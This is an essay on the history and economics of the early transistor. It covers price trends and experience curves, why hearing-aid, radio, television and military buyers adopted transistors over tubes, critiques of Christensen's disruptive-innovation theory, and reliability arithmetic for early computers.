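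That same year Carl Frosch and Link Derick, also of Bell Labs, found that a layer of silicon dioxide blocks certain impurities. A manufacturer could therefore grow the oxide on a slice of silicon, etch windows in it and diffuse impurities only through the windows. Other Bell Labs engineers showed that light-sensitive coatings could define the windows, so manufacturers could use photography to control the width of each region as precisely as they controlled its depth by diffusion.

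Engineers had used the oxide layer on silicon as a stencil and then removed it. Jean Hoerni of Fairchild, a company that eight former employees of Shockley founded in 1957, proposed leaving it in place to protect the edges of the junctions from contamination. This planar process, which he published in 1960, made transistors more reliable and let manufacturers make large numbers of them on one slice. Nobody found a comparable layer for germanium, so only silicon gained these advantages. Within a few years manufacturers were using the process to put several transistors on one piece of silicon.

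These advances came from several companies, partly because AT&T shared the transistor technology. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) describe in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* how AT&T licensed the patents widely and encouraged licensees to visit. They argue that AT&T expected to gain more from other people's improvements than it would lose in revenue. By 1956 over sixty companies were working on semiconductor devices. In 1959 industry and government together spent $70.2 million on semiconductor research and development, equal to 17 percent of that year's $401.6 million in semiconductor sales.

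### Output and price

In mid-1952, Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production* (1952) listed the mail-order price of a transistor as $18. American factories were making fewer than 100 junction transistors a month, and their monthly output of all types that was not already committed came to only a couple of thousand.

Manufacturers sold 1,317,327 transistors for $5,122,266 in 1954, an average of $3.89 each. In 1955 they sold 3,646,802 for $12,252,741, or $3.36 each. Sales reached about 13 million in 1956, according to Gernsback's *Transistor Growth* (1957), while tube makers sold over 464 million tubes. Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce the trade association's figures for the following years. The last column totals the silicon sales.

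| Year | Germanium sold (millions) | Average price | Silicon sold (millions) | Average price | Total silicon sold since the start of 1957 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27.7 | $1.85 | 1.0 | $17.81 | 1.0 |
| 1958 | 45.0 | $1.79 | 2.1 | $15.57 | 3.1 |
| 1959 | 77.5 | $1.96 | 4.8 | $14.53 | 7.9 |
| 1960 | 119.1 | $1.70 | 8.8 | $11.27 | 16.7 |
| 1961 | 177.9 | $1.14 | 13.0 | $7.48 | 29.7 |
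| 1962 | 213.7 | $0.82 | 26.6 | $4.39 | 56.3 |
| 1963 | 249.4 | $0.69 | 50.6 | $2.65 | 106.9 |
| 1964 | 288.8 | $0.57 | 118.1 | $1.46 | 225.0 |
| 1965 | 333.6 | $0.50 | 274.5 | $0.86 | 499.5 |

Silicon transistors cost almost ten times as much as germanium ones in 1957 and less than twice as much in 1965. Manufacturers still sold more germanium transistors in 1965, but silicon transistors brought in more money, about $236 million compared with $167 million.

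The average price covers a wide range of products and customers. Texas Instruments' *Domestic Price Schedule* (1960) listed germanium transistors for radios at $3.25 to $5.00, two or three times the average for that year. Some of the difference may come from discounts on large orders, and some from cheap types that pulled the average down. Changes in the mix of products and customers could also explain why the average price of germanium transistors rose in 1959 although output grew by 72 percent.

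### The experience curve

An experience curve shows how much unit cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. If every doubling cuts the cost by the same percentage, the curve is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) named it in 1966, according to Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. Aircraft makers already knew of a narrower "learning curve", in which labor hours per unit fell 10 to 15 percent with each doubling. BCG applied the idea to total cost, and its *Perspectives* put the usual decline at 20 to 30 percent after inflation.

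Total sales of silicon transistors rose from 1.0 million at the end of 1957 to 499.5 million at the end of 1965, which is just under nine doublings (8.96). Over the same period the price fell from $17.81 to $0.86, or to 4.8 percent of its starting level. If each doubling multiplied the price by the same factor r, then r to the power 8.96 equals 0.048, which makes r about 0.71. The price therefore fell about 29 percent for each doubling of total sales.

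The earlier sales figures total about 18 million transistors by the end of 1956, nearly all of them germanium. With later germanium sales added, the total grew from 46 million at the end of 1957 to 1,551 million at the end of 1965, or 5.1 doublings. Over that period the price fell to 27 percent of its starting level, a drop of about 23 percent per doubling. The germanium and silicon rates are both in BCG's range. Correcting for inflation would raise them by only a percentage point or two, and counting the few silicon transistors sold before 1957 would also raise silicon's rate slightly.

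The smooth rate for silicon covers two very different periods. The price fell about 11 percent per doubling up to 1960 and about 41 percent per doubling from 1960 to 1965. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the faster decline to the planar process. Projecting the earlier rate forward from 1960, even with exact knowledge of future sales, would have given a price of about $6.50 for 1965, but the actual price was $0.86.

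Price is also an imperfect guide to cost. According to the industry website SemiWiki, Texas Instruments sometimes priced a new transistor below cost to win sales, expecting to profit once higher volume had cut the cost. Texas Instruments' lead in silicon until 1958 may also have kept prices high at first, in which case part of the later fall came from competition. SemiWiki nevertheless describes revenue per transistor as following a highly predictable curve from 1954 to 2019. Jumps and pauses that do not average out over eight years can do so over six decades.

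The curve also does not prove that making more transistors caused the price to fall, since time, research spending and output all increased together. But there is some direct evidence of learning in the factories. The manager of RCA's transistor plant told Gernsback in 1957 that the main difficulty was training new workers and controlling the process, and that the proportion of defective units was falling, especially for types that had been made for a few years.

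Still, cumulative sales doubled much faster for transistors than for tubes. According to Dukat, tube makers had been selling about 250 million tubes a year for new radios and televisions alone, which comes to 3 billion over twelve years. Even at the 1956 rate of 464 million a year, doubling that total would take over six years. The number of transistors ever sold more than doubled in 1957. If each doubling had cut prices by the same percentage for both, transistor prices would therefore have fallen much faster.

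### What tube makers could and could not improve

Tubes also improved, though some of the most impressive work came before the transistor. Raytheon developed the subminiature tube, about half the size of a cigarette, in the mid-1930s (Smith, 2025, *Tiny Tubes*). It was first used in hearing aids. During World War II, engineers adapted it for the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell near its target. The military versions withstood shocks of 20,000 g, the same figure Morton reported for point-contact transistors in 1952.

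In 1945 the Belmont Boulevard, a pocket radio with five subminiature tubes, went on sale. Its batteries did not last long, and the listener had to use an earphone because the tubes could not supply enough power for a loudspeaker. The Hughes Digitair, a 120-pound airborne computer, used 481 subminiature tubes.

One later improvement in tubes came about because of the transistor. Once the output stage of a car radio could use a power transistor that ran directly from the battery, designers wanted the remaining tubes to do the same. Tubes usually had about 100 volts on the plate, which in a car required a bulky and unreliable power supply. Manufacturers offered tubes that worked with 12 volts. These delivered little power, but the power transistor needed only about 3.5 milliwatts to drive it. Tubes stayed in use for a few more years as a result.

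In 1959 RCA introduced the Nuvistor, a triode about the size of a thimble with a metal and ceramic body instead of glass. It performed well in television tuners and other high-frequency equipment, but it still had a heater, which used a little under a watt.

Better construction could not remove the limit set by a tube's heater. At 725 °C, a typical temperature for an oxide cathode, a perfectly black surface radiates 5.6 watts per square centimeter, and a real cathode radiates somewhat less. Making the cathode smaller saves heat but reduces the available current in the same proportion. Running it cooler also saves heat, but the number of electrons emitted falls much faster, roughly halving with a drop of 50 degrees. Transistors avoid this trade-off because impurity atoms in the crystal supply mobile charges at room temperature.

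The cathode also made tubes hard to pack closely together. A smaller tube with the same cathode produces nearly as much heat, which has to escape through a smaller surface. The cathode's coating slowly deteriorates at high temperature, which limits the tube's life even when it carries no signal.

### Do old technologies improve when threatened?

Historians and economists use the term "sailing-ship effect" for the improvement of an old technology in response to competition from a new one. The name comes from the idea that sailing ships improved rapidly in the nineteenth century because they were competing with steamships. If the effect is general, a new technology that starts out worse has to catch up with an old one that is improving faster than before.

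The evidence from shipping is mixed. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, combined statistics with a review of maritime history and found that merchant sailing ships modernized before steam became an effective competitor. On this view, the effect is named after a case in which it did not occur. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, ran a new statistical analysis and concluded that the effect did occur. *Leader follower dynamics in real historical time* also found a non-linear link between the performance of sail and steam in the late nineteenth century. Much seems to depend on when steam became a serious rival, which is open to disagreement because the contest lasted about sixty years.

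Examples from other industries are easier to find. Rita McGrath, who writes on business strategy, summarizes research in which Daniel Snow found "last gasps" in manual typesetting, steel bicycle frames and an older style of computer processor. In each case the threatened technology improved quickly, which slowed the adoption of its replacement. The usual explanation is that worried managers invest more in the old product. An old product can also incorporate the new technology, as tube car radios did when they gained a transistor output stage. Or the old technology can lose the uses it suits least first. After transistors replaced tubes in hearing aids and portable radios, the remaining tubes were, on average, doing jobs that suited them better, even if no tube had improved.

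The history of tubes gives the sailing-ship idea only limited support. The 12-volt tube and the Nuvistor came after the transistor, and the Nuvistor looks like a response to it, but the subminiature tube and the rugged military tubes came before it. Tube makers were also not clearly in decline in the 1950s. Television Digest (1959) reported that factory sales of picture tubes and receiving tubes were well above their 1958 level in the first half of 1959, though 1958 was a recession year.

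Many tube makers also stood to gain more from adopting the transistor than from defending the tube. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that they were diversified electronics companies, so the transistor threatened one product line and helped the rest. Norman Krim, who had built up Raytheon's subminiature tube business, persuaded the company to license the transistor and invest $2 million in it. In 1959 Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) and eight established tube makers spent $27.2 million of their own money on semiconductor research and development, half of all company-funded spending in the field.

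## Why some buyers chose the worse device

Most people who bought tubes in the early 1950s had no reason to switch to transistors, but a few did. They paid about five times the price of a tube for a device that was worse on most measures, because the measures on which it was better mattered a great deal in the product they were making or wearing.

### Weighing the measures

A simple model shows how this can be a sensible choice. Suppose a buyer compares a new device with an old one on n measures. Let d be the new device's lead on a measure, which is negative where it trails. Let w be the weight of that measure, meaning the number of dollars one unit of it is worth in the buyer's use. The new device is the better purchase if

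w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > extra price

Suppose the new device is one unit worse on ten measures, one unit better on two, and $12 more expensive. A buyer who values every measure at $1 a unit would lose $8 worth of performance and pay $12 more, so that buyer keeps the old device. Another buyer values the two better measures at $10 a unit and the other ten at 50 cents. This buyer gains $20, loses $5 and pays $12 more, for a net gain of $3. The two buyers agree on the facts about the device but choose differently because they want it for different uses.

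The weight buyers give a quality depends on how much of it a device has. Once a device has enough, more adds no value, but too little can rule the device out, as low voltage did for transistors in television video amplifiers.

The model can also be made to fit any purchase after the fact if the weights are chosen freely. It is informative only where the weights can be estimated independently, as they can be from battery and electricity bills.

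### Hearing aids

A typical hearing aid of 1952 was a three-tube amplifier that its owner wore all day. The owner had to keep buying two kinds of battery, an A-battery to heat the filaments and a high-voltage B-battery to drive current through the tubes. Speech lies mostly below a few thousand cycles a second, where even the first junction transistors gave their full gain. An earphone needs very little power, and body heat is far below the temperatures at which germanium fails. The transistor's lower speed, output and heat tolerance therefore hardly mattered, while its low power consumption saved the owner money on batteries every month.

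In December 1952 the Sonotone Corporation began selling a hearing aid with a transistor in place of one of its three tubes. It cost $229.50, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. TIME reported Sonotone's claim that a B-battery would last six months in it instead of three or four weeks, and an A-battery twice as long as before. At that rate, the owner would buy two B-batteries a year instead of 13 to 17. In March 1953 *Fortune* put the price of a hearing-aid transistor at perhaps $5 to $8 and that of a subminiature tube at $1 to $1.60, according to Burgess's (2009) history of Raytheon's semiconductor business.

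Replacing one tube with a transistor added $3.40 to $7.00 to the parts cost. If a B-battery cost $1.50, the owner saved $16 to $23 a year on B-batteries alone and recovered the difference in two to five months. If it cost 50 cents, recovery took five to fifteen months. This difference in battery price may explain why American Heritage put the payback at a few months and Friedel, in Invention & Technology, put it at a year.

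The extra cost was also small compared with the price of the whole instrument. The three transistors in an all-transistor aid added $10 to $21, or 4 to 9 percent of what Sonotone charged. Parts had long been a minor share of the price. Mills writes in *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization* that Eugene McDonald, the president of Zenith, paid nearly $200 for a hearing aid in 1943 and later learned that the same parts cost a tenth as much in radios and telephones.

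The industry switched within two years. According to Friedel, three quarters of hearing aids contained transistors in 1953, and 97 percent used only transistors by 1954. Annual sales rose from 225,000 to 335,000 in one year. Transistors probably attracted some people who had never bought a tube aid, although part of the increase may have come from owners who replaced a tube aid early.

Many wearers had already accepted worse sound in exchange for a smaller hearing aid. Mills reports that tube aids could amplify by up to 70 dB, while most of the older carbon aids, which used a telephone-style transmitter, reached only 15 dB. As late as 1939, AT&T's engineers still expected carbon models to lead in sales because they were smaller. But size does not explain the first transistor sales, because Sonotone's hybrid was no smaller than earlier models. Mills also quotes the historians Braun and Macdonald,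 who pointed out that hearing aids shrank far more between 1938 and 1945 than in the following eight years. Only the last of those eight years included transistors, so the comparison mainly shows how far makers had already shrunk the tube aid. Lower battery costs seem to have attracted the first buyers of transistor aids, and the cases shrank as makers found other small parts to go with the transistor.

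Hearing-aid makers still had to deal with the transistor's faults. Raytheon, which supplied tubes to 95 percent of them, began making point-contact transistors in 1948, but the makers returned most of the transistors because a slight knock ruined them. Bell Labs had reported that its own prototypes survived 20,000 g, but Burgess notes that Raytheon's improved point-contact type of 1952 was specified to withstand only 900 g.

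The junction transistor was sturdier but had trouble with moisture. Mills writes that in 1953 Zenith's customers found that body humidity could destroy the transistors within weeks. Norman Krim of Raytheon remembered only a few failures, on the Gulf coast and the Mexican border, which the company soon fixed. His colleague Frank Dukat wore several transistors inside his clothes for a month and none failed. In 1954 Dukat published field data in which transistors were twice as reliable as miniature tubes. Dukat had a stake in the result, and within a year Raytheon had moved at least some of its production to sealed metal cases.

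Variation between transistors mattered less in hearing aids than it would have in a larger product. A hearing aid held three transistors and sold for around $200, so makers could afford to sort the parts by hand. Raytheon labeled the best of each production run CK718 and kept them for hearing aids. It sold the next best as the CK721 and the weakest to hobbyists as the CK722. Zenith then color-coded its transistors for the three stages of the amplifier, and Maico adjusted the circuit to suit each one.

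Hearing aids were a foothold market, a small group of buyers who already find a new technology worth having while most buyers still prefer the established one. Krim visited about a dozen manufacturers in two weeks and came back with $3 million in orders. At $5 to $8 each, those orders covered 375,000 to 600,000 transistors. If the figure of 335,000 hearing aids is for 1954 and nearly all of them held three transistors, they used almost a million of the 1.3 million transistors sold that year. In 1956, factories made that many tubes in less than a day.

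### Television sets

The same calculation gives the opposite result for a television that plugs into the wall, even in 1965, when the average germanium transistor cost 50 cents. *Anxiety Amid Affluence* (Gomolak, 1965), a report in the trade magazine *Electronics*, described how 13 companies planned to put transistors into their color televisions, most of them in hybrid sets that kept some tubes. Admiral expected its 19-inch hybrid to draw 160 watts, compared with 265 for its all-tube equivalent.

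For a set that is on five hours a day, the 105-watt difference comes to about 190 kilowatt-hours a year. At 2.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households then paid, the owner saves less than $5 a year. Philco planned to charge about $450 for a 19-inch hybrid, while its 21-inch all-tube set sold for about $370. The owner would need about 17 years to recover the extra $80 and would have a smaller screen. Several engineers expected hybrids to cost only 5 to 10 percent more than tube sets, but recovering even that much on a $370 set would take four to eight years.

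Reliability probably mattered more to television owners than electricity use did. Leonard Dietch of Admiral thought that wide use of transistors would double reliability. The engineers disagreed about performance. J. E. Brown of Zenith said that no transistor on the market kept unwanted stations out of the picture as well as a tube did. Raymond Osborn, whose company sold transistor tuners and had made more than 100,000 of them that year, replied that its tuners were competitive with tube tuners in noise and gain.

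The circuits that sweep the electron beam across the screen were the hardest to build with transistors, because they had to handle 25,000 volts. A manager at the General Motors division that made transistors knew of only one that could do it alone, an experimental model that cost $100. Two transistors at about $8 each could share the load, but only if they switched at exactly the same moment. Of the companies interviewed, only General Electric thought the whole set could already do without tubes.

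Most designers therefore made the choice circuit by circuit. They first used transistors in the stages that handled weak signals and kept tubes where the voltage was high, so Philco's hybrid had 32 semiconductors and 16 tubes. Some of the demand also had little to do with measured performance. An engineer at Muntz, another television maker, estimated that customers would pay an extra $30 or more for the word "transistor".

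### Military buyers and Bell's licenses

Soldiers had to carry their radios, so military buyers cared more about size and battery life than price. During the war the US Army Signal Corps had used a six-pound one-piece radio. Friedel writes that its batteries were heavy and ran down quickly, and that the sets soon broke down in extreme heat or cold. The Signal Corps began making its own transistors on a very small scale in 1949. By 1953 the armed services were paying for half of Bell Labs' transistor research and underwriting the cost of factories. According to Burgess, the Signal Corps funded Western Electric, General Electric, Sylvania and Raytheon to develop manufacturing methods, and in return each company agreed to build capacity for 3,000 transistors a month.

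The military paid to improve transistors before they were good enough for most of its equipment, while hearing-aid makers could buy only transistors that already worked. The military also influenced which kind of transistor Bell Labs worked on. Shockley recalled that efforts to improve the junction transistor were "practically negligible" for about nine months after the first one was made in April 1950. He resumed the work during the Korean War because he saw a use for junction transistors in proximity fuzes for mortar shells, where even miniature tubes were too bulky. Hearing aids took most of the output in 1954, so the transistor had a market without the military, but the war had contributed to the development of the type that hearing-aid makers bought.

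AT&T's licenses brought in companies that had their own customers. From late 1951, its manufacturing arm offered to license the patents for $25,000, credited against later royalties. It had agreed with the military to deal only with firms in NATO countries. It waived the charges for hearing aids. In April 1952, engineers from Raytheon and 24 other manufacturers attended a symposium and received a two-volume manual, later known as Ma Bell's Cookbook.

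Know-how also passed between manufacturers. General Electric taught Raytheon its alloy method in exchange for radar data, and a General Electric engineer later said that management must have placed very little value on its semiconductor work.

### Pocket radios

Texas Instruments, which made instruments for the oil industry and locating devices for the navy, was among the licensees. According to Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*, Texas Instruments vice president Pat Haggerty committed $2 million in the spring of 1954 to a portable radio that would sell for about $50, when the company's total revenue was about $25 million a year. Its marketing manager approached every major American radio manufacturer and "got no encouragement from any of them". Haggerty eventually found a partner in Industrial Development Engineering Associates (IDEA), a small Indianapolis company that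 made television antenna boosters and owned the Regency brand.

Price mattered far more for a $50 radio than for a $229.50 hearing aid. Transistors then cost $10 to $15 each, so the eight in the first working prototype would have cost more than the finished radio. Texas Instruments cut the number to six. IDEA's engineer Richard Koch replaced one with a diode, which slightly reduced amplification, and designed a circuit in which one transistor did the work of two. Texas Instruments then agreed to supply sets of four for $10, although fewer than 10 percent of the transistors it made were usable. Haggerty was counting on high volume to bring the cost down. The transistors still made up a fifth of the radio's price, compared with 7 to 10 percent for three transistors in a hearing aid.

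The Regency TR-1 went on sale in October 1954 for $49.95, considerably more than a portable tube radio. Its loudspeaker was 2¾ inches across, the smallest anyone had made. Demand quickly exceeded the 1,500 or so sets that were ready, and Regency made at least 100,000 over the next year or so, though its marketing director had predicted 20 million in three years. Texas Instruments broke even. Haggerty later said that a price of $60 or $65 would not have hurt sales and would have paid for more products. Within a few years both companies had stopped making pocket radios.

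Asymco's *The parable of the transistor* (2010), a post on a business analyst's blog, describes the TR-63, made by the Japanese company Sony in 1957, as the radio that young people could carry away from their parents to listen to rock and roll. A teenager with no other radio was choosing between the TR-63 and no radio at all, rather than comparing it with the set in the living room. In the model, the old device therefore drops out of the comparison and every quality of the new one counts in its favor.

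But small size did not guarantee sales. Mills cites the historian Michael Schiffer, who found that one of the first pocket radios, which used subminiature tubes, failed because it looked too much like a hearing aid.

### Disruptive innovation

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed a theory about cases like the pocket radio, which he called disruptive innovation. Many people now use the term for any upheaval in business, but Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, define it more narrowly, as a process in which a smaller company with fewer resources successfully challenges established ones.

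Established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, who are usually also the most profitable. In doing so, they give some groups of customers more than they need and ignore others. An entrant offers one of the neglected groups something more suitable, often at a lower price. The established firms do not respond vigorously because they earn more elsewhere. The entrant then improves its product until mainstream customers find it good enough, and disruption has occurred once these customers buy it in volume. Christensen contrasts disruption with sustaining innovation, which makes a good product better for a company's existing customers.

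Clayton Christensen distinguishes two kinds of foothold. Low-end footholds are among existing customers who would settle for a less capable product, and new-market footholds are among people who did not buy such products before. His example of a new-market foothold is the transistor pocket radio, which the makers of tabletop radios largely ignored. He originally assumed that every disruption began at the bottom of an existing market, and added the new-market category later.

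*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) uses the transistor to show how an incumbent can go wrong. In its account, RCA and other established companies put transistors into products for their existing tube customers, an approach the paper calls "cramming". Sony sold transistor radios to teenagers, moved on to televisions as transistors improved, and eventually disrupted RCA. The weighting model may explain why cramming is expensive. Existing customers already have a tube product that does well on the measures they care about, so the company must bring the transistor up to that standard before it can sell them a transistor product.

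Christensen and colleagues attribute the incumbents' behavior to how companies allocate money. Managers favor projects with high margins and identifiable customers, and a small market with unfamiliar customers offers neither. A company can therefore understand a new technology well and still spend too little on its first good use.

### Tests of the theory

In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), Danneels objected that Christensen had never given clear criteria for calling a technology disruptive. He suggested that a disruptive technology changes the measures on which companies compete. In the weighting model, this means that a measure with little weight gains a large one. Danneels also pointed out that all of Christensen's cases were successes. A theory built only from successes cannot show how often technologies with the same beginnings fail. He named the Iridium satellite telephone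 as a potentially disruptive technology that failed.

Danneels also raised the practical objection that Christensen's charts track one or two measures over time, such as the capacity and size of a disk drive, whereas a car buyer weighs more than a dozen. Incumbents also failed less regularly than the theory implied. Danneels cited a study of office products and consumer durables in which established firms introduced about 75 percent of the radical innovations after the Second World War.

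*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (King and Baatartogtokh, *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2015) tested the theory more broadly, using 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. The researchers interviewed one or more experts on each case about four elements of the theory. They did not mention disruption until the end of the interview, so that the experts would not fit their answers to the theory. If experts on the same case disagreed, the researchers counted the answer that favored Christensen.

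| Element of the theory | Cases in which the experts did not find it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, these percentages would still produce all four together in four or five of the 77 cases by chance. Seven is not much higher, so the survey gives little evidence that the elements form a single pattern.

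The element of the theory that failed most often is also the most open to dispute. King and Baatartogtokh's survey covered whether products had improved faster than "most customers" could absorb, while Christensen's 2015 article says only that incumbents exceed the needs of some segments. King and Baatartogtokh could reply that they were testing his 2003 book, which stated that products almost always improve beyond what customers in any given tier of the market can use. They concluded that managers should treat the theory as a warning, not a prediction.

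Christensen and colleagues answered their critics in general terms in the 2015 article. They complained that too many people who wrote about disruption had never read a serious work on it, and that critics attacked faults that later versions of the theory had corrected. They argued that the ride-hailing company Uber, often cited as an example of disruption, did not qualify because it started with mainstream taxi customers and a service that was arguably better. They also said that failed entrants do not count against the theory, because a disruptive path need not end in success.

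This defense is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. If an entrant can follow the path and fail, or succeed without following it, neither outcome alone is much evidence for or against the theory. Evidence for it has to come from predictions that are more accurate than those of some other method.

The 2018 article describes an attempt to gather such evidence. Michael Raynor, one of Christensen's co-authors, gave business students disguised plans for ventures that Intel had backed, about 10 percent of which had survived. The students were significantly more accurate at picking the survivors after basic instruction in the theory. The article acknowledges that the sample was small and that survival is a crude stand-in for market leadership.

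### What became of the tube makers

The theory only partly fits the early transistor. The first large group of buyers were existing customers for tube hearing aids, not people the tube makers had neglected. Raytheon, which supplied the transistors, already dominated that market. Krim said he went into semiconductors "to protect our multi-million dollar subminiature tube sales". There is also little sign that tubes had become better than these buyers needed, since they wanted smaller instruments and lower battery bills. In Christensen's terms, the transistor was a sustaining innovation for Raytheon.

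The pocket radio is a better example of established companies ignoring a new market. The big manufacturers turned Texas Instruments down when it looked for a partner to build one, and a small company took the job. But Raytheon, General Electric, Emerson and RCA all announced competing radios during 1955, so they ignored the market for a year at most.

Raytheon was the world's largest transistor maker from 1952 to 1955 and gave up semiconductors in 1962. It had trouble keeping up with better transistors. Burgess quotes a recollection that the alloy process was "still not very well controlled" after ten to twelve years, and Dukat remembered sorting the output of one plant into 200 lots. Texas Instruments had silicon transistors in production from 1954. Raytheon's main business, radar and missiles, continued after it left semiconductors.

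National Union, another tube maker, started semiconductor research in 1952, was selling transistors by 1953 and stopped making them in 1954, according to EEJournal. Philco spent heavily on transistors and computers, and Ford bought it in 1961, four years before Philco announced its hybrid color set.

Christensen's main example, RCA, is the most disputed. RCA was still the leading maker of color televisions in 1965, eight years after the TR-63. It sold its television business to General Electric in 1986, and General Electric soon passed it to the French company Thomson. Christensen could reply that disruption often takes decades, but a longer interval means there are more other causes to consider.

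Langlois (2019), in *Organizing the Electronic Century*, discusses two explanations for RCA's decline. The business historian Alfred Chandler blamed RCA's managers, who in his view abandoned the research and related products that had made the company strong and bought unrelated businesses. Langlois puts more weight on how RCA made its money. From the late 1920s it licensed its patents as a package, which made it uneconomic for most other companies to do their own radio research. RCA collected about $96 million from television patents between 1952 and 1956. It also earned a great deal from color picture tubes, at first as the only supplier. As other firms learned to make the tubes, the advantage passed to companies that could assemble sets cheaply, which were increasingly Japanese.

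Langlois also treats Sony as the exception. Most of the Japanese companies that entered the American market started with cheap black-and-white and portable sets and store-brand models, and relied on American technology, notably RCA's. This pattern resembles Christensen's low-end foothold more than his story about teenagers, and does not depend on RCA having misjudged the transistor.

Asymco noted that its table of later hit products includes none of the companies that led consumer electronics before the transistor, such as RCA, Zenith, Philco and Philips, but the table depends on which products its compiler counted as hits. Philips was strong enough to buy Magnavox in 1974, and by 1981 it had acquired what remained of Philco and Sylvania. According to Langlois, RCA and Zenith supplied most of the product innovations in television through the 1970s, so neglect of new technology is unlikely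 to explain their decline.

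## What transistors made possible that tubes could not

A hearing aid held three transistors, and even a color television needed only a few dozen tubes or transistors. The comparison between the two devices changes when one machine needs thousands of them. Ian Ross, the former president of Bell Labs, recalled that in the early years his colleagues measured the transistor against the tube and worked to close the gap. The circuit engineer Bob Wallace told them they had it all wrong. Transistors were small and used little power, so many of them could be packed together without overheating, and signals would have only a short way to travel, as computers required. Wallace thought the transistor mattered because it could do "things that the vacuum tube could never do".

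Ross published this recollection almost fifty years later, when the outcome was known, and the wording may be more polished than it was at the time. But the argument rests on simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

### Counting failures

If a part lasts m hours on average, it has roughly a 1-in-m chance of failing in any one hour. A machine with N such parts therefore has about N/m failures an hour, or one every m/N hours. In a machine with 10,000 parts, one fails about every hour if the parts last 10,000 hours on average, and about every 100 hours if they last 1,000,000.

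Users care most about whether the machine will finish a job. If failures are independent and come at a steady rate, a machine with N parts, each with a mean life of m hours, has a chance of e^(−Nt/m) of running for t hours without a failure. A machine with 10,000 parts therefore has about a 90 percent chance of finishing a ten-hour calculation if the parts have a mean life of a million hours, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance if they have a mean life of 10,000 hours.

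ENIAC had 17,468 tubes. If they had been ordinary tubes that lasted 2,000 hours, one would have failed about every seven minutes. But its designers ran the tubes well below their ratings, and one designer, J. Presper Eckert, recalled that a tube failed about every two days. Multiplying 48 hours by 17,468 tubes gives about 840,000 tube-hours per failure, so about 1 percent of the tubes failed in a year. Builders could therefore make tubes much more reliable by running them below their ratings, which weakens the simplest version of Wallace's argument.

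Treating tubes gently can only reduce failures so much. In *Small Computers in a Large World*, which opened a computer conference in December 1954, Adams (1955) mockingly quoted a novel whose giant computer of 1990 has 500,000 tubes and fills ten floors. With tubes as reliable as ENIAC's, that computer would lose one every hour and 40 minutes, and with ordinary tubes one every 14 seconds. At ENIAC's ten watts per tube, it would draw 5 megawatts.

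The largest real tube computers had about a tenth as many. IBM built them in the 1950s for SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defense network, with roughly 50,000 tubes each. At ENIAC's failure rate, such a machine would lose a tube every 17 hours. The Air Force put two computers at each site so that one could take over from the other. A site drew up to 3 megawatts. Tubes could therefore serve a machine of 50,000 devices if the customer would pay for a spare computer and the electricity.

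### Heat and distance

ENIAC drew 174 kilowatts and took up 3,000 cubic feet. On average, each cubic foot held only about six tubes but gave off 58 watts of heat. Packing the tubes ten times as densely would have meant removing ten times as much heat from the same space.

The spacing also limits speed. A signal travels along a wire at roughly 20 centimeters per billionth of a second. In a machine that takes a millionth of a second for each step, a 20-meter wire uses up a tenth of the step, which is tolerable. If the step takes a hundred-millionth of a second, the signal covers only 2 meters, and a room-sized machine cannot work at that speed however fast its individual tubes are. Wallace's points about heat and distance are therefore connected, because parts that give off less heat can sit closer together.

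### The first transistor computers

At the University of Manchester, the research student Dick Grimsdale and Douglas Webb demonstrated a transistor computer on 16 November 1953. It had 92 point-contact transistors and 550 diodes, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. A single point-contact transistor had two stable states, so it could store one binary digit, which takes two triode tubes. The university's existing computer had 4,000 tubes, filled a large room and drew 27 kilowatts. Grimsdale (2003) recalled in *50th Anniversary of the "Transistor Computer" at the University of Manchester* that the transistor machine drew 150 watts.

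Transistors account for only part of that 180-fold saving. The tube machine drew 6.75 watts per tube. The transistor machine's 150 watts come to 1.6 per transistor if the figure is for the 1953 prototype, or 0.6 if it is for the enlarged 1955 version, which had 250 transistors, so the saving per device was between fourfold and elevenfold. The rest came from building a smaller and slower computer, which kept its working registers on a rotating magnetic drum.

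Grimsdale also wrote that unreliable transistors severely hampered the work. At Bell Labs' cautious 1949 estimate of 10,000 hours per transistor, a machine with 250 transistors would have one fail every 40 hours on average. The 1955 machine ran for only about an hour and a half between errors. The 40-hour figure counts only permanent failures, but a transistor that malfunctions for an instant can also spoil a calculation. The company Metropolitan-Vickers later built six machines to a version of the design, and they served its engineers reliably for several years.

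According to McMillan, in *Memorial Tributes*, Jean Felker had adders, multipliers and storage registers running at 1 MHz at Bell Labs by 1951. The Air Force wanted a digital computer for its aircraft and signed a contract with Bell Labs in 1953. Felker's team finished the prototype, TRADIC, the next year. It had 700 to 800 transistors and more than 10,000 germanium diodes, and it ran on less than 100 watts. Time reported that its essential works took up three cubic feet and that a comparable tube computer would need over twenty times the power, which is more than 2 kilowatts. A tube computer that fit in the same space would use nearly 700 watts per cubic foot, about twelve times ENIAC's power density. Popular Electronics' *TRADIC* (1955) called tube failure and heat the greatest electronic problems of jet aircraft. A lighter TRADIC with junction transistors later flew in a propeller-driven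 transport, where it replaced an analog computer for navigation and bombing.

In two years of continuous running, 17 of TRADIC's roughly 11,000 transistors and diodes failed, or one every six weeks. That is one failure per 11 million device-hours, about thirteen times better than ENIAC's tubes. But most of the devices were diodes, which are simpler than transistors. If all 17 failures had been transistors, the rate would be one per 720,000 transistor-hours or so, slightly worse than ENIAC's tubes.

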